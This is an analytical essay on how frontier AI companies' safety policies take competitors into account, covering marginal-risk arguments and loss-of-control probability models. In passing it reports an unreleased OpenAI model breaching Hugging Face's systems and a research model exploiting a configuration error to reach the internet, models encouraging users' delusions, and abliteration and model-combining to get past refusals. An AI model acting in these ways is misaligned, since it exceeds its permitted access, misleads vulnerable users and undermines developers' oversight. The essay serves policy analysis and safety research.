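Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy since February 2025. He does not think Anthropic should commit to pausing on its own. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He also expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, a company that stopped work and raised the alarm would look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He can imagine circumstances in which a pause would be right, but does not trust anyone to define them in advance.

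One difficulty is that a company may become unable to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone else that they are dangerous. He calls this a grey zone. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic had paused during those months, it would have had little public evidence to justify the decision.

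Karnofsky also thought the old policy demanded the impossible. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and the company would then have needed to protect the models' weights from state-backed attackers. He saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting Anthropic's work so much that the effect would be similar. By contrast, he says, the ASL-3 protections against misuse were hard to build but achievable. He believes the policy led Anthropic to make its models harder for users to trick than they would otherwise have been, because staff in many departments knew the company had publicly set this goal.

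Karnofsky's most troubling reason is that the policy put pressure on Anthropic's own judgment. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would require it to slow down or stop, which would greatly harm the company and, he thought, do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he did not want its risk assessments to keep facing that pressure.

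Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher. It admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also dropped its promise to explain, when a model crossed the lower threshold, how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

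These dates fit Karnofsky's account of the pressure, but also a less flattering one, in which Anthropic removed a rule shortly before it would have taken effect. In Anthropic's favour, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the old policy did not yet require one.

One way to get an honest finding is to make its consequences less severe for the company, and another is to have an outside body make it. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and let such a body judge whether Claude had crossed the threshold. That would not have satisfied Karnofsky, because he thinks pausing would usually be a mistake. The pressure he describes is a good reason to take the judgment away from the company, but only his doubts about pausing unilaterally are a reason to drop the promise.

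He feared that if Anthropic waited until a model crossed a threshold and then used its exception, other developers would learn that they could discard such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He preferred to change the policy openly while the risk from existing systems was, in his opinion, not yet high.

### What Anthropic still promises about its competitors

Unlike the old exception, the competitor clauses in an appendix to version 3.0 set out when competitors' behaviour would oblige Anthropic to be more careful. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. For now, Anthropic applies this test only to AI research.

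If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the promise expires when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Alder were eight months ahead and needed twelve months of safety work, the pause would use up its lead, and Alder could then resume development with a third of the work unfinished.

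Anthropic also promises to match or exceed its competitors' overall standard, delaying if necessary, when there is strong evidence that they are careful. This applies only if every competitor that has highly capable models, or will soon have them, can make strong safety arguments. Under this rule, Alder would not have to delay if it had four careful rivals and one careless one.

Neither promise would apply in many realistic races, because several developers are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and its policy now says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

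The remaining clause covers particular safeguards. If a competitor adopts one that reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could do the same at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up. For example, if a competitor's new filter blocked twice as many dangerous requests for the same money, Anthropic would try to match it, but would not necessarily hold back a model in the meantime.

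Karnofsky expects little good or harm from the appendix. He regards it as a statement of intentions, because companies know too little about each other's safeguards, and about models still in training, to make firmer promises. But he thinks it could help prevent a race to the bottom if every relevant developer took the same approach.

Anthropic has also had trouble saying which models count as highly capable. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, gives two tests. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has reached twice its earlier pace and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic decided that steady progress would not meet the second test, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help. For example, if human researchers alone could now manage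 only half the earlier pace and AI restored it, AI would have doubled the rate of progress without meeting the test. Anthropic excluded such cases because it wants to detect the start of an acceleration, and here the existing trend might simply continue. AI could therefore do much of Anthropic's research before either of the promises to delay applied.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic promised to disclose more information to compensate for its weaker commitments. Every three to six months, it will publish a Risk Report on its released models and some that it uses only internally. It will assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards for each type of threat, and will explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It will also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' systems.

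Anthropic defines "marginal risk analysis" as arguing that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in light of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it concludes that the industry's absolute risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by such an argument, the report must also cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
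- what good it expects from keeping its models available or building better ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether to approve the report. If the argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say in who sits on the board, must also approve it. Anthropic does not define "major role," so whether this extra approval is required depends largely on how its leaders describe their own reasoning.

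The definition also assumes that the risk from other systems is unavoidable, which is part of what a company using this argument ought to show. If the leading developers could agree to hold back, some of that risk would be avoidable. The required account of Anthropic's dealings with governments and other developers would at least give readers some evidence of whether it had tried to reach such an agreement.

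Outsiders have a limited role in checking this. Anthropic must obtain an external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to assess the risk. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request a review. Anthropic had promised to share the complete reports with all staff who hold its regular clearance, but the July revision reduced this to at least 200 employees. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share with everyone in a growing company.

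### Whether the new policy is better

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to view it more favourably. They compare three things the company could have done. It could have kept its promise and paused when necessary, which by its own account would have left it behind its competitors and unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise but used its exception instead of pausing, which would have tempted it to argue that its added risk was small even when it was not. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more about its risks. They think the last option is best because being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company would not follow.

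This reasoning is sound if Anthropic would never have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely, and Karnofsky does not believe any frontier developer would stop for long because of a policy like this. But nobody tested the promise, and a company that expects to break a promise has some reason to call it unrealistic.

Anthropic also still has an incentive to understate the risk it adds, because a Risk Report can rest on the claim that Anthropic makes little difference, and Anthropic makes that estimate itself. It must now publish the comparison and, when the comparison matters most, persuade its board and the Trust. This is an improvement on a footnote, although Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

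They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators. Keeping it would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. They doubt that Anthropic would achieve the same effect by admitting to a high risk in a report while defending the release. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

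Critics suggest promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of its competitors, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval for every model above a certain level of ability. Because these promises would cost relatively little, competition does not explain why Anthropic has not made them. Critics also argue that if companies cannot solve the problem alone, Anthropic should, by its own logic, press harder for regulation.

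However, they welcome that the new policy covers models Anthropic uses only internally, because a model can be dangerous before its release. They also value the published list of safety goals, called a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The old policy named stronger standards for future models but hardly defined them. The new goals are not binding, but outsiders can see whether Anthropic has met them.

### OpenAI's four conditions

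OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets two capability thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A "High" model could significantly worsen existing dangers, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create an unprecedented kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

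OpenAI added a competitor clause in April 2025. If another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in the same area. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the change, lists four conditions:

1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the situation has really changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
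3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The framework adds that OpenAI will share information to support its claim to be more protective than the rival.

These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception in one way. Anthropic could act when a rival was about to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI must confirm that the rival has already done so.

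The condition that a developer stay ahead of its rival still allows large cuts in safeguards. If a rival's filters stopped 20% of dangerous requests, Alder could cut its own figure from 99% to 25% and still be more protective. Whether it could make so large a cut would then depend on the condition about overall risk, and so on how many attackers would switch from one model to the other. OpenAI makes that judgment itself and does not say how large an increase in risk would be "meaningful".

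Fortune (2025) emphasised that, under the change, OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Fortune's reading is fair, since the clause covers Critical models. But the clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards but not abandon them, and the framework otherwise requires OpenAI to halt development of Critical models until it has specified adequate protections.

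A part of the framework that has attracted less attention also takes competitors into account. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, decides whether any model's safeguards are sufficient, it weighs, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments". It looks at which competitors have models above the thresholds and how well they protect them. This comparison is part of the ordinary approval process, and the four conditions do not apply to it. A careless competitor could therefore lead the group to judge a safeguard sufficient without OpenAI announcing any adjustment.

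### Comparisons inside the definition of danger

Some companies take competitors into account earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous. In its 2025 framework, Meta reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Suppose Alder used this test and a rival had already released a model that could help an attacker through every step. Alder's equally capable model would not uniquely enable the attack, so it would stay below the threshold and Alder would not have to add the safeguards required above it.

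Amazon and Microsoft used milder versions of the same idea in 2025. Amazon asked whether a model gives material help beyond other publicly available research or tools. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Both assessments change as other developers release more.

A company can avoid this by fixing the date of the baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021. In a footnote to version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic describes its baseline for novel chemical and biological weapons as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 cannot change either baseline, although both companies allow for competitors elsewhere in their policies.

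Google DeepMind's 2025 framework was closer to Anthropic's present position. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The framework had no equivalent of OpenAI's conditions for adjusting safeguards in response to competitors.

The table compares Anthropic's clauses of 2026 with the other companies' wording of 2025.

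| Company | Trigger | Conditions | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with a clear lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until the safety argument is strong or the lead is gone | None tied to the clause |
| Anthropic, with careful competitors | All competitors with such models have strong safety arguments | Match their overall standard, and delay if necessary | None tied to the clause |
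| Anthropic, when a competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better and no more costly to adopt | Make a significant effort, with no delay required | None tied to the clause |
| Anthropic, relying on marginal risk | Industry-wide risk is high, and a comparison helps to justify going ahead | Board and Trust approval if the comparison plays a major role | Four extra subjects in the Risk Report |
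| OpenAI | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Confirmation, no meaningful increase in overall risk, and safeguards still stronger than the rival's | Public acknowledgement and supporting information |
| Google DeepMind | Other organisations do not adopt similar safeguards | None tied to the comparison | None tied to the comparison |
| Meta | Other tools already enable the same catastrophe | The model must "uniquely enable" it to reach the top category | None tied to the comparison |
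| Microsoft and Amazon | Available tools already give similar help | Only the additional help counts | None tied to the comparison |

### Whether anyone has used a clause

As of December 2026, no company appears to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards because of a rival. OpenAI's use of its clause should be the easiest to notice, because the company promised to acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI's announcements in 2026 instead moved toward stronger safeguards.

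In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had found that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and suspended much of its work on Astra until it could meet a tougher security standard. The new monitoring also adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

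OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to improve safety practices across the industry and to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI. He treated competitors' progress as a reason for more protection, whereas under OpenAI's clause their carelessness is a possible reason for less.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI required models to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

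These delays show that a leading developer can stop for a while without waiting for its competitors. They are weaker evidence about the pauses that worried Karnofsky, which might have lasted years. OpenAI stopped for eleven days in September to fix a fault it had already found in its own systems.

The rewrite could change the competitor clause. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the 2025 clause was presumably in force when the rewriting began.

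The evidence about Anthropic is less direct. Its policy mentions the danger that one developer will pause for safety while others go ahead without strong safeguards, and Anthropic still wrote in version 3.4 that this situation "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky said in February that, in his opinion, Anthropic had not gone ahead with a high-risk system. Both statements suggest that Anthropic had not needed to defend a model by pointing to its competitors. But Anthropic wrote the "has not yet arisen" sentence for version 3.0 and kept it through four revisions, so it may not reflect a fresh judgment in July. A Risk Report that relied on marginal risk would be better evidence, and readers could recognise one by its discussion of competitors and of Anthropic's efforts to encourage regulation.

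Outsiders may also see companies use these clauses less often because companies need them less. OpenAI's advisory group can consider rivals whenever it reviews a model, and Meta's test can leave a model out of the top category because similar models exist. Anthropic no longer promises Level 4 security for its future models, so it could release one without that security and wouldn't need to invoke an exception.

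## When a rival's weaker safeguards leave total risk unchanged

Competitor clauses assume that once a rival has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a company that weakens its own adds little to total risk. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the increase would be "small". Williams and colleagues find the assumption doubtful for misuse and even more doubtful for accidents and loss of control.

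### Misuse, where attackers choose the model

Suppose that 100 people a year want an AI's help with a weapon. A rival's model helps anyone who asks, and Alder's model is just as capable. Alder's strict safeguards would stop 99% of the people who try its model, and its basic ones would stop 80%. If all 100 people go to the rival, they all get help whether Alder's safeguards are strict or basic.

Suppose that 40 of them have heard only of Alder. If Alder switches from strict to basic safeguards, the average number of these 40 it helps rises from 0.4 to 8, and the total number who get help from anyone rises from 60.4 to 68. So total risk stays the same only if bad actors know about the rival's model. Williams and colleagues call that assumption questionable, because a model's dangerous abilities may not be public knowledge and an attacker may just use the best-known product. A company with a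 famous chatbot therefore has less reason than an obscure one to copy a careless rival's safeguards.

Attackers must also be able to switch to the rival's model easily. They probably can in most cases, but moving from an ordinary chatbot to an open-weight model can take computing equipment and technical skill. If 15 of the 60 people who know about the rival's model cannot get it to work, 55 people depend on Alder. Weakening Alder's safeguards then raises the number who get help from about 45.6 to 56.

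Switching to a model with weaker safeguards has become easier. A technique called abliteration changes an open-weight model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 models altered this way, compared with about 600 in 2024. Software can now do this in a few minutes, on a laptop that the head of one AI security company says costs about $400.

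Even so, most documented criminal activity so far has used closed-weight models, which run on the developer's own computers, according to RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), a commentary from a British defence think tank. Its examples come from threat reports by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which mostly see what happens on their own systems and so would mostly miss a criminal running an open model at home. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* makes a similar point, that Anthropic could discover people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on.

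We therefore cannot tell from the threat reports what share of misusers have left for unguarded models. The reports do show that some have stayed with guarded ones while thousands of unguarded models were free to download. These people may not know about the alternatives, may find them hard to use, or may want a more capable model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities. In any of these cases, a closed-model developer that relaxed its safeguards would give these people something they do not already have.

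Safeguards can also lead defenders to switch models. When Hugging Face recently investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on Claude models misclassified its attempts to take apart the attackers' code as an attack and blocked them, so it used open-weight models instead. Strict safeguards can therefore hinder legitimate users, and a company may fairly weigh that when deciding how strict to be. But this drawback exists whether or not a rival is careless.

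For misuse, the remaining condition is that attackers gain nothing by using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider this unlikely. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that people could produce hacking scripts and other harmful material at much higher rates by dividing the work between models than by using either model alone. A strong model that refuses malicious requests can do the difficult parts that look innocent, while a weaker model that accepts such requests does the easy, plainly malicious parts.

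This finding partly supports competitor clauses and partly undermines them. Alder's strict safeguards achieve less than they seem to, since an attacker can still get the innocent-looking parts of a task from Alder and take the rest elsewhere. But a weaker rival's model cannot do the parts that are both difficult and plainly malicious. Alder's strict safeguards block those parts, so Alder would supply them if it relaxed its safeguards. This would not apply if the rival's model were equally capable at everything, but models from different companies seldom are.

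Some evidence suggests that real attackers combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company has increasingly stopped actors who appeared to be using several. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes a Russian actor who used ChatGPT to write prompts for what seemed to be another company's video model. Some Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to research phishing automation that they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that Anthropic had reported one of the actors it disrupted. The head of a company that sells deepfake detection told IT Brew (2025) that bad actors switch models when providers ban them. He has a product to sell, and the published examples are better evidence that people use models side by side than that they move to the least protected one.

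### Accidents, where the number of users matters

An AI causes an accident when it harms people by behaving in ways that nobody intended, for example by giving bad health advice or encouraging a user's delusions. People face this risk from whichever model they already use, because nobody is looking for the most dangerous one.

Suppose that a chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, and one with strong safeguards harms one in a million. The rival has 20 million users and weak safeguards, so it harms 200 people a year. Alder has 100 million users and strong safeguards, so it harms 100. If Alder weakens its safeguards to match its rival's, it will harm 1,000, and the total will rise from 300 to 1,200. The rival's weak safeguards don't reduce this added harm, because they neither protect Alder's users nor reduce their number.

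Companies' existing safeguards against such harms are imperfect. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's mid-2025 tests of its own and OpenAI's models, in which models from both companies sometimes validated simulated users' apparent delusions. The models usually disagreed at first and suggested that the person seek help, but became encouraging after a few turns if the person ignored them. Since every leading model had some version of this fault, any company could have pointed to another that shared it.

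The competitor clauses would rarely apply to harms like these, because safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes. But accidents can happen in areas the frameworks cover, such as hacking, as the Hugging Face breach showed. A company that runs ten times as many agents with the same safeguards gives them roughly ten times as many chances to cause a similar accident. Williams and colleagues add that structural risks, which come from how AI changes institutions and incentives, may grow as more companies deploy risky models.

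### Loss of control at several developers

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and people cannot stop it. It could happen separately at each developer, and nobody has to choose a badly protected model for it to happen. If the risks are independent, meaning that a failure at one company makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least one failure among *n* developers is

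1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ),

where *p*₁ is the first developer's risk, *p*₂ the second's, and so on. Each bracket is the chance that one developer avoids failure. Multiplying them gives the chance that everyone does, and subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that somebody does not.

Small risks nearly add up. Williams and colleagues say that if one model has a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, a second such model could double the probability. The formula gives 1.99% for the two together. When the risks are large, each extra developer adds less than the one before, because another developer has probably already caused the failure.

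| Risk at each developer | One developer | Two | Three | Added by the third | Third developer's addition as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.99% | 2.97% | 0.98 points | 33% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 27.1% | 8.1 points | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 65.7% | 14.7 points | 22% |
| 80% | 80% | 96% | 99.2% | 3.2 points | 3% |

Suppose that Alder stays in business but weakens its safeguards, raising its own risk from 2% to 8% while its rival's risk stays at 10%. By the same formula, total risk rises from 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8%, to 1 − 0.9 × 0.92, or 17.2%. Alder's own risk rises by 6 percentage points, and total risk rises by 5.4. In general, the increase in total risk equals the increase in Alder's risk multiplied by the chance that every other developer avoids failure.

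So Alder can weaken its safeguards without much effect on total risk only if the others are very likely to fail. If the rival's risk were 90%, the same decision would raise total risk from 90.2% to 90.8%. A clause based only on whether the increase is small would permit Alder's decision in this case and might forbid it in the safer one.

These figures assume that one failure is as bad as several, which is reasonable if a single failure would kill everyone. If people can recover from a failure, a second one adds to the damage, so the number of failures matters as well as the chance of having any. Three developers with an 80% risk each would have an average of 2.4 failures between them, and removing one would lower that average by 0.8. A dangerous rival is therefore a much worse excuse when people can survive the harm.

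### How much one developer adds

In *marginal risk is bs*, David Krueger reasoned that with three to ten frontier developers, each should account for a third to a tenth of the total risk. He doubted that dividing the probability of human extinction by three, or even by ten, would make an unacceptable risk acceptable. A tenth of a 20% total risk, for example, would be 2 percentage points.

The table supports his estimate when each developer's risk is small. If three developers each pose a 1% risk, each is responsible for almost exactly a third of the total. His estimate fails when the risks are large, as in the commenter's example, where each developer has an 80% chance of building superintelligence and a 10% chance of aligning it.

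With one developer, the chance of catastrophe would be 80% × 90%, or 72%. A second would raise it by 14.4 points to 86.4%, and a third by only 2.88 points to 89.3%, so the first developer accounts for most of the risk.

The result depends little on the commenter's rule that the first superintelligence decides everything. If each developer had an independent 72% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 92.2% with two developers and 97.8% with three. The third would add 5.6 points, about twice the increase in the commenter's version but only a seventeenth of the total.

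Krueger accepted that his estimate had been too simple and added a footnote to the post. He agreed that the risks are "somewhat overdetermined", since a second rogue AI makes no difference if the first has already killed everyone. But he noted that more developers mean more competition, which might encourage each to take greater risks. In the example, if the arrival of a third developer cut everyone's chance of aligning superintelligence from 10% to 5%, total risk would be 99.2% × 95%, or 94.2%. The third developer would then have added 7.8 percentage points.

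A marginal risk close to zero can mean that a company's safeguards are excellent or that its competitors have already made disaster very likely. A safety policy based only on marginal risk treats these two situations the same, even though the best response to each is very different.

### When developers share the same techniques

The formula assumes that developers' risks are independent, but frontier developers build their models in similar ways. Krueger pointed out that if the danger comes mainly from uncertainty about whether the technology is safe, the developers' outcomes are more like one shared coin toss than separate tosses. In that case, a second developer adds less to the total risk than it would if the risks were independent.

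Suppose every developer uses the same alignment method, and there is a 6% chance that it fails and they all lose control of their models. If the method works, each developer still has a 2% chance of losing control through a mistake of its own. Each developer's risk is then 6% + 94% × 2%, or about 7.9%. The table compares this situation with two others in which each developer has the same risk.

| How failures are related | At least one of two developers fails | At least one of ten fails | Both of two fail |
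|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15.1% | 56.0% | 0.6% |
| Partly shared | 9.7% | 23.2% | 6.0% |
| Always the same for everyone | 7.9% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

In the last row, a second developer adds nothing to the total risk. If the rival's model is going to escape whenever Alder's would, Alder's safeguards against escape make no difference to whether an escape happens. This is the strongest case for applying a competitor clause to loss of control, but Alder would have to know that its failures and its rival's have the same causes. Mistakes in monitoring or security are usually specific to one company.

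Shared techniques also make it more likely that several models fail at the same time. In the example, the chance that both fail is about ten times as high as it would be if the risks were independent. Williams and colleagues worry that escaped models could accidentally make each other's behaviour worse, or deliberately exchange code and strategies and become harder to control. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues that interaction is dangerous even without an escape, because models that are well aligned individually can together produce outcomes that nobody trained them to avoid. Both arguments are about what might happen and are not based on measurements. If they are right, the chance of at least one failure understates the risk that a second careless developer adds.

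### What a developer can know about its rivals

Even if the conditions hold, Alder has to establish that they do. Williams and colleagues divide this into three steps. Alder must determine that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering Alder's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. The paper notes that the companies' safety frameworks explain neither how to carry out these steps nor how to handle the difficulties.

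A company may overestimate what its rival's model can do. Anthropic struggled in 2025 to decide whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. A rival's own claims may not be reliable, because developers have reasons to exaggerate and their tests are hard to compare. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, claims "frontier-level performance" in some categories and says K3 beat Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. A competitor that took these claims as evidence of equal hacking ability could overestimate the model by several months of progress, if the UK institute's estimate for open models applies to K3.

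Outsiders can also easily underestimate a rival's safeguards. Companies keep some of them secret for security or competitive reasons, and someone who can only question the model cannot see measures such as removing dangerous material from its training data. Two companies may also get equivalent protection from different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards. Published policies are little help in judging safeguards against loss of control, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of them describe open research directions instead of working protections.

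The effect on total risk is harder still to estimate, because Alder needs to know who would misuse its model, what else they use and what would count as a meaningful increase. Alder also has an interest in concluding that weaker safeguards would add little risk, because they are cheaper. A company that has paid for strong safeguards may overrate them and underrate everyone else's.

Mistakes become more likely as the number of rivals grows, because one careless rival is enough to trigger a clause such as OpenAI's. Suppose that Alder has five careful rivals and a 10% chance of wrongly judging each of them careless. The formula for independent risks gives Alder a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, chance of finding a careless rival where none exists.

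### What tests between companies have found

Developers could learn more by testing each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Bowman and colleagues found no model from OpenAI or Anthropic "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, did as well as or better than Anthropic's best models on most tests. But OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse when the testers' instructions encouraged it. They gave advice on planning terrorist attacks and making bombs, often in response to a simple request. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, though it resisted more and usually needed a more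 elaborate pretext.

OpenAI (2025) also got mixed results. The Claude models followed a developer's instructions very well when a user tried to override them. They did less well than o3 and a smaller reasoning model, o4-mini, at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training.

If Anthropic had wanted to show that summer that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than its own, GPT-4.1 would have supported the claim and o3 would have contradicted it. The difference between these two OpenAI models mattered as much as the difference between the companies, so a clause may not be able to treat "the rival's safeguards" as a single thing to compare.

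The tests also left out some of the protections that matter most to such a claim. Both companies relaxed filters outside the models so that the tests could run, and they tested the models through a programming interface instead of in the finished products. A model that gave dangerous answers in the tests might be well protected in ordinary use. Anthropic said precise comparison was not its priority because it had more access to its own models and more experience with them, and OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons either.

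One of OpenAI's tests shows how a comparison can be unintentionally unfair. Its testers had worked out, over several turns of conversation, how to make particular models break their instructions, and OpenAI then replayed the same prompts to the other models. The Claude models did well, but nobody had designed these attacks for Claude's weaknesses. Overlooking this would make the rival look better than it was, while a careless reading of the results without filters would make it look worse.

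Testing has become more common since then, but researchers still doubt how much it can establish. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from results about situations outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that refusal rates and single-question tests may not show how models behave in practice, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A refusal rate is one of the few things a company can easily measure about a competitor.

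*AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Future of Life Institute's independent comparison of companies, gives Anthropic the highest overall grade, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind also near the top. Its six subjects include risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Part of its evidence comes from a company survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing policies, six on outside testing before release and three on models used internally. The index is useful for the broader question of which company is better run, but it doesn't measure what fraction of attackers a rival's filters would stop, or how many of those attackers would come to Alder if its own filters were weaker.

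More direct comparisons may be coming. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), citing The Information, reported that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a separate plan for a standards body run by the three companies, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. Common tests would remove some of the differences in method that spoiled the 2025 comparison.

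The reported testing agreement would cover only models already on sale, though companies may also want to know about a rival's unreleased models. It would also bar each company from keeping the other's data. A company might therefore find that its rival's safeguards were weak but have little evidence to show the public. OpenAI's clause, however, requires it to share information that supports its claim to be more careful than its rival.

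## Whether relative standards fall over time

Williams and colleagues argue that safety standards could decline in two ways even if developers could measure each other's models and safeguards perfectly. In a "race to the bottom", one careless developer weakens its safeguards and the others follow. In a "boiling frog" dynamic, many companies each add a risk that looks acceptable, and total risk grows without anyone choosing the increase.

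### One careless developer

Suppose five developers each have safeguards that stop 99% of dangerous requests. One cuts its filters to save money and stops only 80%. If the other four match it, the share of dangerous requests that succeed across the industry rises from 1% to 20%, perhaps within weeks. Williams and colleagues say that judging developers against their competitors in effect lets the least responsible company set the standard for everyone. They think such a race to lower standards is possible unless a government can step in.

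A company can start a decline in standards without trying to undercut anyone. Meta's 2025 framework allowed the company to weigh a model's benefits against its risks when deciding how to release it, unless the model fell in the top risk category. Meta might therefore release a model with light safeguards because it valued open research, and companies that measure themselves against Meta's models could then relax their own safeguards.

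Some commercial pressures instead encourage companies to maintain their standards. A company known for safety may find it easier to win customers and hire good people, and its record may protect its reputation if something goes wrong. The law could also discourage a company from removing a safeguard. Building the safeguard showed that the company knew about the danger, so if someone is hurt after its removal, the company will struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

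This legal risk is smaller for a company that never builds the safeguard. If relative standards are falling, we might therefore see few companies switch off existing protections and more fail to add the ones their next models need.

### Many small increases

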